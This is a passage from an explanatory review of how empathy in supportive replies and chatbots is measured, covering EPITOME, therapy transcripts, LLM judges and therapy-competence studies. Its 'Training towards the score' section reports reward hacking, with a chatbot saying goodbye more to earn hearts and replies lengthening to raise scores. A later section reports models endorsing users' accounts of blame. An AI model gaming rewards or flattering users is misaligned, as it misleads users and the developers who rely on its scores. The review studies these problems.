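Replies with a strong Exploration got 44 per cent fewer likes than replies with none, but 47 per cent more replies. This is probably because someone who reads a question such as "Are you feeling alone right now?" is more likely to write back than to tap a heart. The drop in likes therefore doesn't show that the question was unwelcome.

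This result is a problem for EPITOME's total score, which counts the two kinds of empathy equally. People can respond quite differently to two replies with the same total, and a researcher who looked only at likes would conclude that one kind of empathy puts people off.

Sharma and colleagues take the positive reactions as a sign that their scales capture something important to seekers. That is a reasonable reading, and few other empathy datasets have any evidence of this kind. It doesn't follow that a supporter who wrote more empathetically would gain more likes or followers, because several other things could produce the same pattern:

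- **The post.** A long, candid post gives supporters more to interpret, and its writer may already be more inclined to respond to whoever answers.
- **The people.** Sharma and colleagues also found that women were 32 per cent more empathetic towards women than men were towards men. If women on TalkLife also follow one another more readily, some of the link between empathy and follows comes from gender.
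- **The classifier.** Random grading errors would usually make the links look weaker than they are. But this classifier responds strongly to stock phrases, so the likes may be going to "I'm sorry" and not to empathy in any fuller sense.

The percentages are also relative. If seekers follow 1 in 100 supporters after a reply with no empathy, a 79 per cent increase brings that to fewer than 2 in 100.

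Comparing several replies to the same post would be fairer, because the writer, the problem and the mood would be the same. An experiment would be better still. A forum could offer a randomly chosen half of its supporters suggestions for making their replies more empathetic, then compare how seekers respond to the two halves. Even then, a like wouldn't show that the seeker feels better, because it can also mean "thank you", "I agree" or "I've read this".

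### What clients say in their next turn

Therapy transcripts show more closely how feelings change, because the client's reply directly follows what the therapist says. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of the transcript study described earlier. It analysed 119,233 client turns from 1,573 sessions with 37 clients.

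The researchers took their measurements with the zero-shot prompts that had roughly matched the student raters. Grades for Emotional Reactions, Interpretations and reflective listening tended to rise and fall together, so the researchers averaged these grades into one measure of empathy. Explorations grades followed a different pattern, so they kept those separate. They then used a model to predict each client turn from the therapist's empathy and exploration in the turn just before it, the rapport in the previous session, and the number of sessions so far. They scaled every measure within each client, so the results compare clients only with themselves.

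| Client's next turn | Therapist's empathy | Therapist's exploration | Rapport in previous session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-disclosure | 0.086 | 0.086 | −0.003 |
| Sadness, anxiety, fear and depression | 0.118 | 0.078 | −0.017 |
| Anger, contempt and disgust | 0.020 | −0.011 | −0.004 |
| Enjoyment | −0.037 | −0.041 | 0.017 |

After a more empathetic turn, clients tended to reveal more about themselves and express more sadness and anxiety, but the effects were small. The coefficient for disclosure was 0.086, so when the therapist's empathy was one standard deviation higher, the client's disclosure was 0.086 of a standard deviation higher on average. If both measures followed a bell curve, clients would disclose more than average about 53 per cent of the time after a turn with above-average empathy, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated.

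With so many turns, the links are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are little help in predicting any single exchange. In a second analysis that allows for differences between sessions, Chen and colleagues report that all the predictors together explain 1.1 per cent of the variation in disclosure and 1.6 per cent of the variation in sadness and related emotions. The coefficients for empathy also fall, from 0.086 to 0.064 for disclosure and from 0.118 to 0.097 for the sadness group. Some of the original link therefore arose because certain sessions had more distress from the client and more sympathy from the therapist throughout.

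The same thing can happen within a session, and neither version of the analysis allows for it, because neither includes the client's previous turn as a predictor. Suppose a client starts talking about their father's death. The client is sad in one turn, the therapist responds with sympathy, and the client is still sad in the next. Empathy comes before sadness in the data without having caused it.

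The way the models rated each turn could add to the problem. The prompt for rating a client's emotions included the five preceding turns, including the therapist's reply. A model may therefore rate a client's "I know" as sadder after "That must have been awful" than after a question about next week's appointment. Rating some client turns without the preceding conversation would show how large this effect is, and adding the client's previous emotion to the analysis would address the larger problem.

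The researchers were surprised to find no link between rapport and disclosure, since they had expected clients to open up more as the relationship grew. They point out that the model rated rapport from a transcript, as an outside observer would, and that observers and clients often see the relationship differently. The scaling may matter just as much. It compares each client only with themselves, so someone who trusted their therapist deeply throughout would contribute almost nothing to the estimate. The analysis can detect whether a client discloses more after an unusually good session, but not whether clients who trust their therapists disclose more than clients who don't.

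### When more sadness is progress, and when it is harm

Chen and colleagues suggest that empathy may make clients feel safe enough to acknowledge distress. If so, the extra sadness would be a good sign. They cite research that links emotional expression in sessions with improvement. That link may depend on who judges the emotion, since the meta-analysis *Therapist and Client Emotional Expression* (2018) found that results differed when a third party did the rating.

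The bereaved poster from the beginning shows why sadness alone is hard to interpret. Reading "So every time you think about the good news, you remember you can't ring him" might well make them cry. They may never have put into words why the promotion hurts, and doing so could be a relief. But they might also read the reply alone at midnight, after a week of crying every night, and spend the next three hours going over the loss again. The reply gets the same EPITOME grades in both cases because its text is the same.

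To tell the two apart, a researcher would need information that the reply doesn't contain: how the person felt beforehand, whether the sadness eased or deepened over the following hours and days, and what the person thought of the exchange.

Even the first few seconds of a person's reaction can change how a reply should be judged. In *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023) describe two moments from the therapy of a client they call Paula. In one, the therapist guesses at the self-criticism behind Paula's feelings of failure. Paula sighs, stays silent for 8.8 seconds, says "no", and gives her own explanation. In the other, Paula has been worrying about how to stand up for herself without becoming too aggressive. The therapist sums this up as a healthy balance, and Paula agrees before the therapist finishes speaking.

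EPITOME's annotators would probably grade both remarks as strong Interpretations, since each makes a specific statement about Paula's experience. Only her response shows that one of them was wrong. Elliott and colleagues therefore treat empathy as a three-part sequence in which the client describes a problem, the therapist offers an understanding of it, and the client confirms or rejects that understanding. A benchmark of single replies leaves out the client's confirmation or rejection.

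Their meta-analysis of 43 samples and 2,710 clients found almost no relation between how often therapists reflect clients' experiences back to them and how well therapy goes. The average correlation was −0.01 with what clients did in their next turn and 0.03 with results at the end of treatment. Reflections that summarised several things the client had said had a slightly stronger correlation, 0.15, but it was not statistically significant.

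These averages are probably a little too low, because the team entered a correlation of zero for any result reported only as not significant. Much of the research also concerns motivational interviewing for substance misuse, where a good next turn often means that the client talks about changing rather than disclosing something painful. The result is compatible with Chen and colleagues' estimate for disclosure, which falls within the range of uncertainty around −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10). But it suggests that counting empathetic-sounding remarks, without regard to timing or accuracy, is a poor way to predict whether they help.

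### Therapist empathy and the outcome of treatment

Broader judgements of a therapist's empathy have predicted outcomes better. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2018), in *Therapist empathy and client outcome*, combined 82 samples with 6,138 clients and found an average correlation of 0.28 between the therapist's empathy and the outcome of therapy. That corresponds to about 8 per cent of the variation in outcomes, a respectable amount for a single quality of the therapist. The relation generally held across types of therapy and problem, though its size varied considerably between studies.

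How well empathy ratings predict outcomes depends somewhat on who gives them. In the 2018 analysis, ratings by clients, observers and therapists all predicted outcomes better than tests of empathic accuracy. Clients' ratings seem to be the best predictor of the three, which fits Barrett-Lennard's account. *Perceived Psychotherapist's Empathy and Therapy Motivation as Determinants of Long-Term Therapy Success*, a study of hospital inpatients, cites two meta-analyses in which patients' ratings predicted success better than those of therapists or observers.

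Therapists' ratings of their own empathy may be the least informative. In *Interpersonal Synchrony During a Client–Therapist Role-Play Interaction*, people playing therapists rated their own empathy higher when the conversation focused on emotions than when it focused on solutions, but the people playing clients did not rate the therapists' empathy significantly higher.

The clients' advantage may also arise because a client who is already getting better looks more kindly on the therapist, and the same client often reports both the empathy and the outcome. Observers' ratings avoid this problem. They are also the more relevant comparison for text labels, because an annotator or a model is an observer too. A link between observers' ratings and outcomes could still have another explanation, since some clients may be both easier to empathise with and more likely to recover.

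Accuracy tests predict outcomes poorly, which suggests that a model's skill at inferring emotions may not make it helpful. A therapist can work out exactly what a client feels and still say nothing useful about it. But accuracy is hard to measure well, and a noisy test will predict outcomes badly even if the underlying skill is important.

To defend labelling replies without asking seekers, Sharma and colleagues cited the 2011 version of the same meta-analysis as evidence that empathy correlates strongly with positive outcomes. In that version, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011) found a correlation of 0.31 across 59 samples, which they called moderately strong. But they studied therapists treating clients, whereas an EPITOME label describes a few sentences from a stranger. The finding that reflections alone predict almost nothing shows how much predictive power can be lost when researchers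 record particular remarks instead of judging someone's empathy.

### Rating AI replies higher but choosing people

Seekers can also choose the source whose replies they rate lower. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four experiments in which participants chose whether a person or an AI would respond to them. In the first three, they imagined themselves in a series of situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they picked from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", read a reply that actually came from that source, and rated it.

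In the fourth experiment, participants described six situations from their own lives for which they would appreciate empathy and chose a source for each. They later received replies written for up to two of those situations, one from each source they had chosen.

| Study | Participants | Situations | Chose a human (%) | AI's lead in ratings (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 adults online | Imagined | 57.1 | 0.89 |
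| 2 | 196 students | Imagined | 57.8 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 195 students | Imagined, with better human replies | 62.1 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 148 adults online | Their own | 58.4 | 0.26 |

The last column shows ratings of how heard people felt, except in the first study, which used a general measure of quality. In every study, people chose humans more often but rated AI higher. Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox".

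AI's lead depended heavily on which human replies it was compared with. In the first two studies, five undergraduate assistants each wrote 40 replies to imaginary people. The third study used replies that earlier raters had judged highly empathetic, along with some by trained crisis responders, and the gap shrank to about a fifth of a point. All the AI replies in the first, second and fourth studies came from GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so the gap may differ today.

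Participants also rated only the replies they had chosen to receive. In the fourth study, 140 people returned to give ratings, but 21 of them had picked the same source for all six situations, so they could not compare the two. Anyone who always chose a human rated no AI replies. The others may have chosen a human for their most painful situations and AI for milder ones, and painful situations are harder to answer well. Giving people replies from both sources for the same situation would remove this difference.

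The preference for humans was modest. About a quarter of participants in the first and fourth studies chose AI most of the time. Some people probably alternated between the decks out of curiosity, which would pull the figures towards 50 per cent and make preferences in either direction look weaker than they were.

One explanation for the preference for human empathy is that empathy takes effort, so receiving it from a person shows that you matter to them. The results only partly support this. Replies that seemed to have taken more effort made people feel more heard, especially when a human had written them. But participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans, perhaps because they judged its longer or more careful prose as they would a person's. AI had no consistent advantage over good human replies in how authentic the reply seemed or how connected people felt to the responder,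 and people who choose a human may be hoping for that authenticity and connection.

How people receive a reply also depends on who they think wrote it. Wenger and colleagues describe the experiment that produced the Perceived Empathy data, in which recipients rated AI's replies above people's, but rated replies lower when they were labeled as AI-written. A classifier given only the text must grade identical replies the same, whoever the seeker believes wrote them.

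In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) about the research, Cameron says that people who used AI more often were not noticeably more willing to choose its empathy. Wenger suggests that AI may be most valuable when no human is available. The experiments can't test that idea, because every participant could choose between two replies, while someone whose post has gone unanswered may have no alternative to an AI's reply.

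## What does an empathy score miss when it grades a chatbot's replies?

In most of the benchmarks described so far, models grade replies written by people. Researchers also use classifiers and LLM judges to grade chatbots' replies, rank chatbots, and supply the reward when training them. These scores pick up warm, attentive language, but they reveal little about whether a chatbot makes the same moves in every reply. They also usually don't measure whether it endorses the seeker's account of who or what is to blame, but an LLM judge can detect this fairly well if instructed to.

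### Recognising empathy and producing it

A classifier assigns one of a few labels to a finished reply, while a supporter has to decide what the person needs and whether to ask, advise or just listen, then find the words. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) points out that people can recognise distress without responding supportively. In the 2026 study of people practising with language models, Kumar and colleagues found no relationship between how empathetic participants said they were and how empathetically they wrote, as rated by LLMs.

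GPT-5's results on FACET showed a similar gap between recognising emotions and replying well. Lv and colleagues found that models differed in conversation mainly in empathetic understanding and natural expression. In one scenario, a user hides under the blankets while their parents argue about divorce. Gemini offered "a tight hug" and pictured the user alone under the covers, while Qwen wrote that it could understand "that helplessness and heartache". The researchers judged Qwen's reply accurate but not warm enough. Both models had identified the feeling, and EPITOME's annotators would probably rate both replies as strong on Interpretation.

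A chatbot can also write an acceptable reply without working out much about the person, because some replies suit almost any unhappy post.

### From forum classifiers to LLM judges

An early comparison used classifiers trained on EPITOME's labels. Loh and Raamkumar (2023), in *Harnessing Large Language Models' Empathetic Response Generation Capabilities*, had five LLMs and several older systems answer the opening message of 2,545 conversations from EmpatheticDialogues. Three classifiers then checked each reply for EPITOME's three kinds of empathy, counting weak and strong grades alike. These are some of the results:

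| Source of replies | Emotional Reactions (%) | Interpretations (%) | Explorations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14.0 | 59.6 | 24.7 |
| KEMP (older system) | 33.4 | 46.4 | 26.3 |
| GPT-4 | 41.1 | 82.2 | 26.7 |
| PaLM 2 | 58.5 | 21.7 | 53.2 |
| Vicuna | 68.2 | 60.9 | 36.9 |

Human replies scored lowest on Emotional Reactions, well below KEMP's. But when a man wrote that his wife had been in Germany for two months and he couldn't wait to have her home, KEMP answered, "that is awesome! i hope you have a good time!" The human listener wrote, "i bet you miss her so much". The paper doesn't give the scores for these two replies, but they are a reason to doubt that KEMP was more empathetic than the human listener.

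Loh and Raamkumar attribute the low human scores to the quality of the dataset. The classifiers may also have contributed, because they were trained on mental-health forums, where supporters often express sorrow, while about 40 per cent of the conversations they scored concerned positive emotions such as pride or joy. The researchers acknowledge that the classifiers' training data limits the scores, and that asking users could give very different results.

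LLM judges have since taken over much of this work. In *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on replies from large ones, a process called distillation. They started with 2,000 situations, each with one human reply and four LLM replies. People had rated each reply from 1 to 3. In one situation, someone's takeaway fell through the bottom of its bag. The human reply, which began "NOT THE TACOS!!!!", got a 1, while GPT-4's "I'm really sorry to hear about your tacos" got a 3.

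In the basic version of the method, a small model first learns from highly rated replies by both people and LLMs. It then learns to prefer the LLM's reply in pairs where the human reply is always rated lower, so it may learn to avoid sounding like a person as well as to avoid poor replies. In later versions, GPT-4o rewrites the replies to make them more empathetic.

Xie and colleagues measured progress by having an LLM judge choose between replies from the trained and untrained versions of each small model. For one training recipe, GPT-4o chose the trained version 56 per cent of the time and Gemini chose it 90 per cent of the time, so whether the training looked marginal or highly successful depended on the judge. They had not yet asked people to rate the trained models' replies.

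In *The Pursuit of Empathy*, BN, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) trained eight small models to imitate Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies in invented exchanges with 500 fictional people who had post-traumatic stress disorder. Training made the models' replies more similar to Claude's, but the similarity scores were a poor guide to human opinion. When 116 members of the public rated empathy, the untrained version won 26 of the 48 comparisons and the trained version won 22. This hardly supports the paper's summary that training "generally improves perceived empathy".

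The participants' ratings may not be fully independent of LLMs either. The quality checks included "alignment with gold-standard LLM ratings", which may have excluded some people who disagreed with a model.

### Length, style and unfamiliar text

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that classifiers trained on a single dataset, including EPITOME's, depend on its subject matter, format and rating scale, and so transfer poorly to chatbot replies. They tested several ways of scoring empathy on pairs of chatbot replies to the same question, using human ratings to decide which reply in each pair was more empathetic:

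| Scoring method | Agreement with people (%) |
|---|---|
| An existing warmth score | 31 |
| Classifier trained on about 45,000 varied texts | 76 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 80 |

The warmth score did worse than chance on pairs without ties. The test didn't include the EPITOME classifier, so the evidence against that classifier is still indirect. The judges' results also overstate their ability, because half the pairs compared an empathetic reply with a short neutral one. A judge that always picked the longer reply would get most of those right. Shi and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Gemini were less reliable when the difference was subtle.

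People tend to rate longer replies as more empathetic whatever they contain, according to a review cited in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Length can contribute to empathy, since a longer reply has room to acknowledge a feeling, ask about it and offer help. But researchers need to compare replies of similar length, or adjust for length, before they credit a chatbot with more empathy.

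When Chi and colleagues had GPT-5.3 grade its own replies to Reddit posts, it gave slightly lower marks on average than Qwen3.8-Max did. This is some evidence against the idea that a judge favours its own writing, but Qwen may give higher marks in general. A better test would have each model grade both its own replies and the other's.

### A template that people like

Judges and human raters usually see one reply at a time, so they don't see how alike the replies are. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) identified ten tactics in supportive writing, such as validation, paraphrasing, advice and self-disclosure. They then compared 303 replies from three LLMs with 290 by people with a background in psychology.

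On average, raters gave the LLMs' replies 4.14 to 4.20 out of 5 and the human replies 3.71. *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (Lee, Suh and colleagues, 2024) had found a similar preference, although one research assistant wrote all of its human replies.

The LLMs' replies usually opened by paraphrasing the post and validating the writer's feelings, then gave advice and information. This opening pattern fitted 88 to 92 per cent of the LLM replies and 61 per cent of the human ones. A longer template fitted 83 to 90 per cent of the LLM replies and covered most of the text in each. It fitted 60 to 83 per cent of replies from newer models, an expected drop because the researchers had designed it around the first set.

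A templated reply can still give good advice, and human counsellors learn routines too, but templates become more of a problem over a long conversation. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) measured how often a tactic in one reply appeared again in the next. The rate was 0.27 for human supporters and 0.50 to 0.56 for three older LLMs. Users tended to be less willing to return when the rate was higher, but the correlation was modest (−0.29).

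### Training towards the score

When a score becomes a training target, a model can learn to raise it without improving what the score is supposed to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) gives an example from outside empathy research. Users often react with a heart when a conversation ends, so a chatbot trained to earn hearts began to say goodbye more often. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent.

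Similar problems appear in empathy training. *Echo-N1* (2025) reports severe reward hacking with a reward model that gave only a number, while one that generated text stayed stable. *PEER* (2025) found that replies became more repetitive late in training and added a penalty for redundancy.

Zhan and colleagues measured what happens with and without such a correction. They trained small models with a reward for the quality of each reply, then tried adding a reward for novelty:

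novelty = Σ pₖ × ln(pₖ / qₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of tactic k in the new reply and qₖ is its share in the previous one, after adding 0.1 to each count to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose the previous reply had two sentences of validation and two of advice. A new reply with the same mix has a novelty of 0, and one with four questions and nothing else has a novelty of about 2.9.

The table shows results for the larger of the two models. The last column is the number of tactics per reply divided by ten, which is roughly how often tactics would recur if they were chosen at random for each reply.

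| Source of replies | Words | Empathy score (1 to 5) | Tactics per reply | Reuse rate | Reuse by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21 | 2.90 | 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Untrained model | 75 | 3.75 | 4.7 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Trained for quality | 205 | 4.62 | 6.6 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Trained for quality and novelty | 170 | 4.67 | 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

Training for quality alone raised the empathy score, but it also nearly tripled the length of the replies, despite a penalty for exceeding a target length. The reuse rate also rose, probably because longer replies contain more tactics and so overlap more by chance. The novelty reward shortened the replies and also brought reuse below the chance level, while keeping the empathy score high.

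The human supporters' low score is a reason to doubt the LLM judge that assigned it. The researchers had checked the judge against experts only on the human replies, where agreement was reasonable (weighted kappa of 0.58), and then used it on chatbot replies several times as long. The untrained model may be more supportive than these people were, but the judge may also overrate longer, more explicit sympathy.

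A chatbot's empathy score can also rise while its accuracy falls. When Shi and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to write like the user's closest friend, its empathy score rose from 3.47 to 4.67 out of 5, but its accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43 to 22 per cent. The same instruction slightly raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on that task, so warmth doesn't always reduce accuracy. Both models' empathy scores improved, so those scores alone wouldn't reveal the difference.

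### Soothing, reframing and endorsing

Chi and colleagues took 2,991 posts from two Reddit communities for venting and two for advice, and had GPT-5.6 Luna answer each post three times. It answered once with no special instructions, once after being told it was the writer's close friend, and once after being told it was the writer's licensed therapist.

Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5 then graded the replies with the nine-behaviour rubric described earlier, from 0 (absent) to 4 (strongest). A statistical analysis of the 8,930 replies that both judges had graded sorted the behaviours into three groups:

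| Group | Behaviours | Replies with each behaviour (%) | Friend instruction | Therapist instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Validating feelings; calming; affirming the person's worth | 80 to 93 | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframe | Suggesting another interpretation; explaining the psychology; disputing a judgement of blame | 68 to 85 | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorse | Agreeing about blame; stating guesses about motives or outcomes as fact; intensifying emotion | 19 to 40 | +0.21 | −0.10 |

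The last two columns show the change, in standard deviations, from the version with no special instructions. Both instructions made the replies more soothing. The friend instruction also led to more endorsement and slightly less reframing, while the therapist instruction had the opposite effect on both.

These shifts are modest. Adjusting for length widened the gap in endorsement between the friend and therapist versions from 0.31 to 0.43, so length doesn't explain that gap. The therapist version's small lead in soothing was no longer reliable after the adjustment, so it may have come from length.

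Most of the extra endorsement was calm in tone. Replies from the "friend" were no more likely than replies from the "therapist" to intensify the emotion, but they stated guesses about motives or outcomes as fact 13 percentage points more often and agreed about blame 7 points more often. Posts from the venting communities drew more endorsement than requests for advice did, and the gap between friend and therapist was wider on the venting posts.

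Soothe and Endorse were almost unrelated across the replies, with a correlation of 0.04. How comforting a reply is therefore barely predicts whether it agrees with the seeker's account.

### Two equally warm replies

Suppose someone writes, "My best friend forgot my birthday. Fifteen years, and she obviously doesn't care about me. I've cried all day." Two replies both begin, "I'm so sorry. After fifteen years, it makes sense that this hurts so much. You've been a loyal friend to her." The first ends with "She clearly doesn't care about you the way you care about her," and the second with "There may be another reason she forgot."

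Under the two sets of instructions, plausible grades would be:

| Measure | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| EPITOME total (out of 6) | 4 | 4 |
| Validating feelings (out of 4) | 3 | 3 |
| Affirming worth (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Suggesting another interpretation (out of 4) | 0 | 2 |
| Stating a guess about motives as fact (out of 4) | 3 | 0 |

EPITOME credits both replies for expressing sorrow and recognising why the day hurts. It has no scale for the last sentence, which could affect whether the seeker phones the friend or ends the friendship.

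The second reply isn't necessarily better. If the friend has ignored messages for a year, the seeker may be right, and "there may be another reason" could sound like an excuse for her. Chi and colleagues accept that endorsement can be appropriate, for instance after unfair treatment. They didn't measure whether endorsement harmed anyone. Their rubric identifies endorsement, but someone still has to decide whether the facts support it.

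### Who notices endorsement?

To check the judges, Chi and colleagues compared their grades with those of the two counselling-trained experts whose disagreement over endorsement came up earlier. They also recruited 94 US adults without clinical training. The figures below are weighted kappas:

| Raters compared | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
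| Experts' average and Qwen | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Experts' average and Claude | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Experts' average and lay average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The experts agreed that an endorsing behaviour was present in 30 instances. By majority vote, lay raters detected 18 of them, or 60 per cent. They were better at recognising when endorsement was absent, doing so in 86 per cent of the cases where the experts agreed it was absent. They rated all three versions about equally helpful, with averages from 2.73 to 2.87 out of 4.

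Chi and colleagues call this a blind spot in evaluations based on user preference. Their evidence supports the weaker claim that helpfulness ratings can't replace a check on endorsement. With only 30 instances, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 42 and 75 per cent, a range that includes lay raters' 67 per cent for reframing. The friend and therapist versions also differed only modestly in endorsement, so similar helpfulness ratings are not surprising.

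The LLM judges did better. They used a rubric that included examples at each level and instructions to look for guesses about other people's motives stated as fact. With this rubric, both judges agreed substantially with the experts' average on endorsement. An empathy score therefore misses endorsement largely because researchers don't ask the judge to grade it.

The judges' results warrant caution. As with Gemini earlier, the models' close agreement with the experts' average doesn't mean that they outperformed the experts. The researchers also chose the test replies to cover the full range of Qwen's endorsement grades, which makes agreement easier than on ordinary replies. For several behaviours, the rubric's lowest mark above zero describes a reply that lacks the behaviour and should therefore have scored zero.

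Asking an LLM directly about a behaviour doesn't always measure it reliably, either. In the earlier comparison with communication experts, LLMs judged whether a supporter had dismissed someone's emotions and barely agreed with the experts. Those models were older and the instructions were different, so the result may not carry over, and each new question needs to be checked against human ratings.

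Chi and colleagues suggest checking chatbot replies for strong endorsement and adding some reframing where appropriate. But if developers trained a chatbot to lower its endorsement score, it could learn to do so by doubting everyone, including people who have described their mistreatment accurately.

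## Can these benchmarks show that a model is fit for support or therapy?

An empathy benchmark alone can't show that a model is fit to support people, because labelling someone else's reply is only a small part of the job. Researchers have tested other parts directly. One chatbot came across as warm in full sessions but used therapy techniques unevenly, and some models still give dangerous answers to people in crisis. Trials suggest that chatbots built for therapy can ease depression, at least in the short term. How much of this evidence a developer needs depends on what the model will do.

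### From labels to fitness, step by step

Someone who treats a high score as evidence that a model is fit for therapy relies on an argument like this:

| Step | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. The model labels replies as trained people do. | Agreement with several raters on new replies |
| 2. The labels capture what matters to seekers. | Seekers' own ratings and later wellbeing |
| 3. A model that labels replies well also writes good ones. | Ratings of the model's own replies |
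| 4. Good single replies add up to a good conversation. | Whole sessions with real people |
| 5. The model has the other skills that therapy requires. | Tests of technique, crisis response and restraint |
| 6. People who use it do better than they otherwise would. | Randomised trials that also count harms |
| 7. The results hold for the released product and all its users. | Subgroup results and monitoring |

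The first step has the best support, though the evidence is weaker for labels of understanding than for labels of questions. The evidence for the second and third steps is weak. *Can LLMs Move Beyond Short Exchanges to Realistic Therapy Conversations?* warns that isolated question-and-answer tests may overestimate a model's competence, which is a reason to doubt the fourth step.

Even if each link were moderately strong, labelling scores would be only weakly related to how much users improve. Suppose models' labelling scores correlate at 0.5 with the quality of the replies they write, and reply quality correlates at 0.3 with users' improvement. If labelling skill is related to improvement only through the replies, the overall correlation is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so labelling scores would account for about 2 per cent of the variation in improvement. The 0.3 is probably too high, since it is slightly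 above what Elliott and colleagues found for broad judgements of a therapist's empathy.

Good evidence for a later step can make up for missing evidence for an earlier one. If a trial showed that a chatbot reliably helped people with depression, it would hardly matter that the chatbot mislabelled forum replies. But a perfect labelling score wouldn't show that the chatbot helped people, so a trial would still be needed.

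### Four roles

| Role | What the model does | Who can catch its mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Checking supporters' messages | Grades a volunteer's draft and suggests changes | The volunteer, before sending it |
| Everyday emotional support | Talks with people about ordinary difficulties | Usually nobody but the user |
| Assisting a clinician | Drafts messages or grades recorded sessions | The clinician, if they look closely |
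| Treating a disorder | Delivers a course of therapy | Staff, if the service has any |

An empathy benchmark is most relevant to the first role, where the model's job is to grade replies. A developer would still have to show that volunteers write better messages with the feedback and that seekers notice the difference. Higher grades aren't enough, since pasted-in phrases can raise them.

Labels could also help clinicians. A supervisor might use grades like those from Chen and colleagues' prompts to decide which sessions to review. A wrong grade could waste some of the supervisor's time or leave a poor session unread, but the supervisor wouldn't rely on it to treat anyone.

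A model used for support or therapy writes to someone who may be distressed, alone and inclined to trust it. Treating a disorder also requires assessment, a plan and techniques that suit the person, none of which EPITOME measures.

### Therapy skills in whole sessions

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a structured treatment that helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Researchers often grade its delivery with the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which covers general skills, such as showing understanding, and specific skills, such as applying a suitable technique. The maximum score is 66, and 40 is the usual threshold for competence.

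Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, applied this scale to a chatbot. Sixty-five young adults with mild to moderate distress each had one session with the chatbot. The researchers then compared the chatbot's scores with those of human therapists in 18 earlier studies.

Dolan (2026) reports in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* that the participants were university students and that each session lasted 30 minutes. A second model tracked the conversation and the elapsed time, and prompted the chatbot when it was time to move to the next phase. Trained graduate students graded the transcripts.

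The chatbot reached 40 points in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for the human practitioners. It did better than them on general skills, including empathy and validation, but had trouble identifying students' key beliefs, guiding them towards their own insights and adapting techniques to each person. An empathy benchmark would have measured its strengths but not these weaknesses.

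The comparison with people depends on which earlier studies are included. The chatbot was 0.296 standard deviations worse when compared with all of them. Compared with the six that had the best methods, the difference was 0.083 and not statistically significant. Compared with five of medium quality, the chatbot was 0.516 better. Most of its overall deficit must therefore come from the remaining studies, which presumably had the weakest methods.

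These results don't show that the chatbot is equal to a therapist. The raters knew they were grading an AI, and they used a scale designed for audio or video recordings. The researchers also excluded students with severe distress or a diagnosed disorder, who would have been harder to treat.

Earlier comparisons were less favourable to AI. Psychiatric News (2025) describes a test in which 75 mental-health professionals graded transcripts without knowing AI was involved, and a psychiatrist outperformed ChatGPT-3.5 in most areas. In *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024), three clinical psychologists compared peer counsellors' sessions with an LLM's. The counsellors' small talk, self-disclosure and culturally familiar language led to higher empathy and collaboration. The LLM was at a disadvantage, though, because it was responding to the patient's side of a finished conversation, so the patient couldn't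 react to anything it wrote.

In *Move by Move*, Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) studied what models do in a session, not how well they do it. They sorted therapists' turns into ten "moves", such as asking questions, reflecting feelings, explaining how a problem works and teaching a skill. Five licensed psychologists tested the categories on 19 human transcripts and 18 artificial ones. On the human transcripts, the psychologists' agreement with one another averaged 0.627 (Krippendorff's alpha), and an LLM classifier agreed with them about as well (0.644).

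The researchers then tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra in two settings. In one, each model read part of a real transcript and wrote the therapist's next turn. In the other, it ran whole sessions with another model playing the client.

With real transcripts, the models asked questions more often than the human therapists, sometimes when the client had already said enough to move on. They rarely explained how a problem works. They continued teaching a skill if the human therapist had started, but almost never started teaching one themselves, so skill teaching nearly disappeared from the sessions they led. Giving the models the ten moves as tools to choose from roughly halved their average difference from the human therapists, but skill teaching still made up at most 2 per cent of moves in model-led sessions.

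Much of this questioning would score well on EPITOME's Explorations scale. Each specific question can get the top score, even in a session where the client never gets anything to try.

The human therapists' habits are not necessarily the right target for a model. The therapists were speaking aloud and could respond to cues that text leaves out. Baldo and colleagues did not measure whether any mix of moves helped clients, and they left crisis handling out of the study. Most of the researchers work for Sword Health, a digital health company.

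### Questions designed to expose faults

In *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), Ruishan Liu's group at the University of Southern California asked 100 mental-health professionals to look for problems that general ratings might miss. The study used 100 questions from a public forum where licensed therapists reply. Each question had three answers from LLMs and one from a therapist, and five professionals graded each answer without knowing who had written it.

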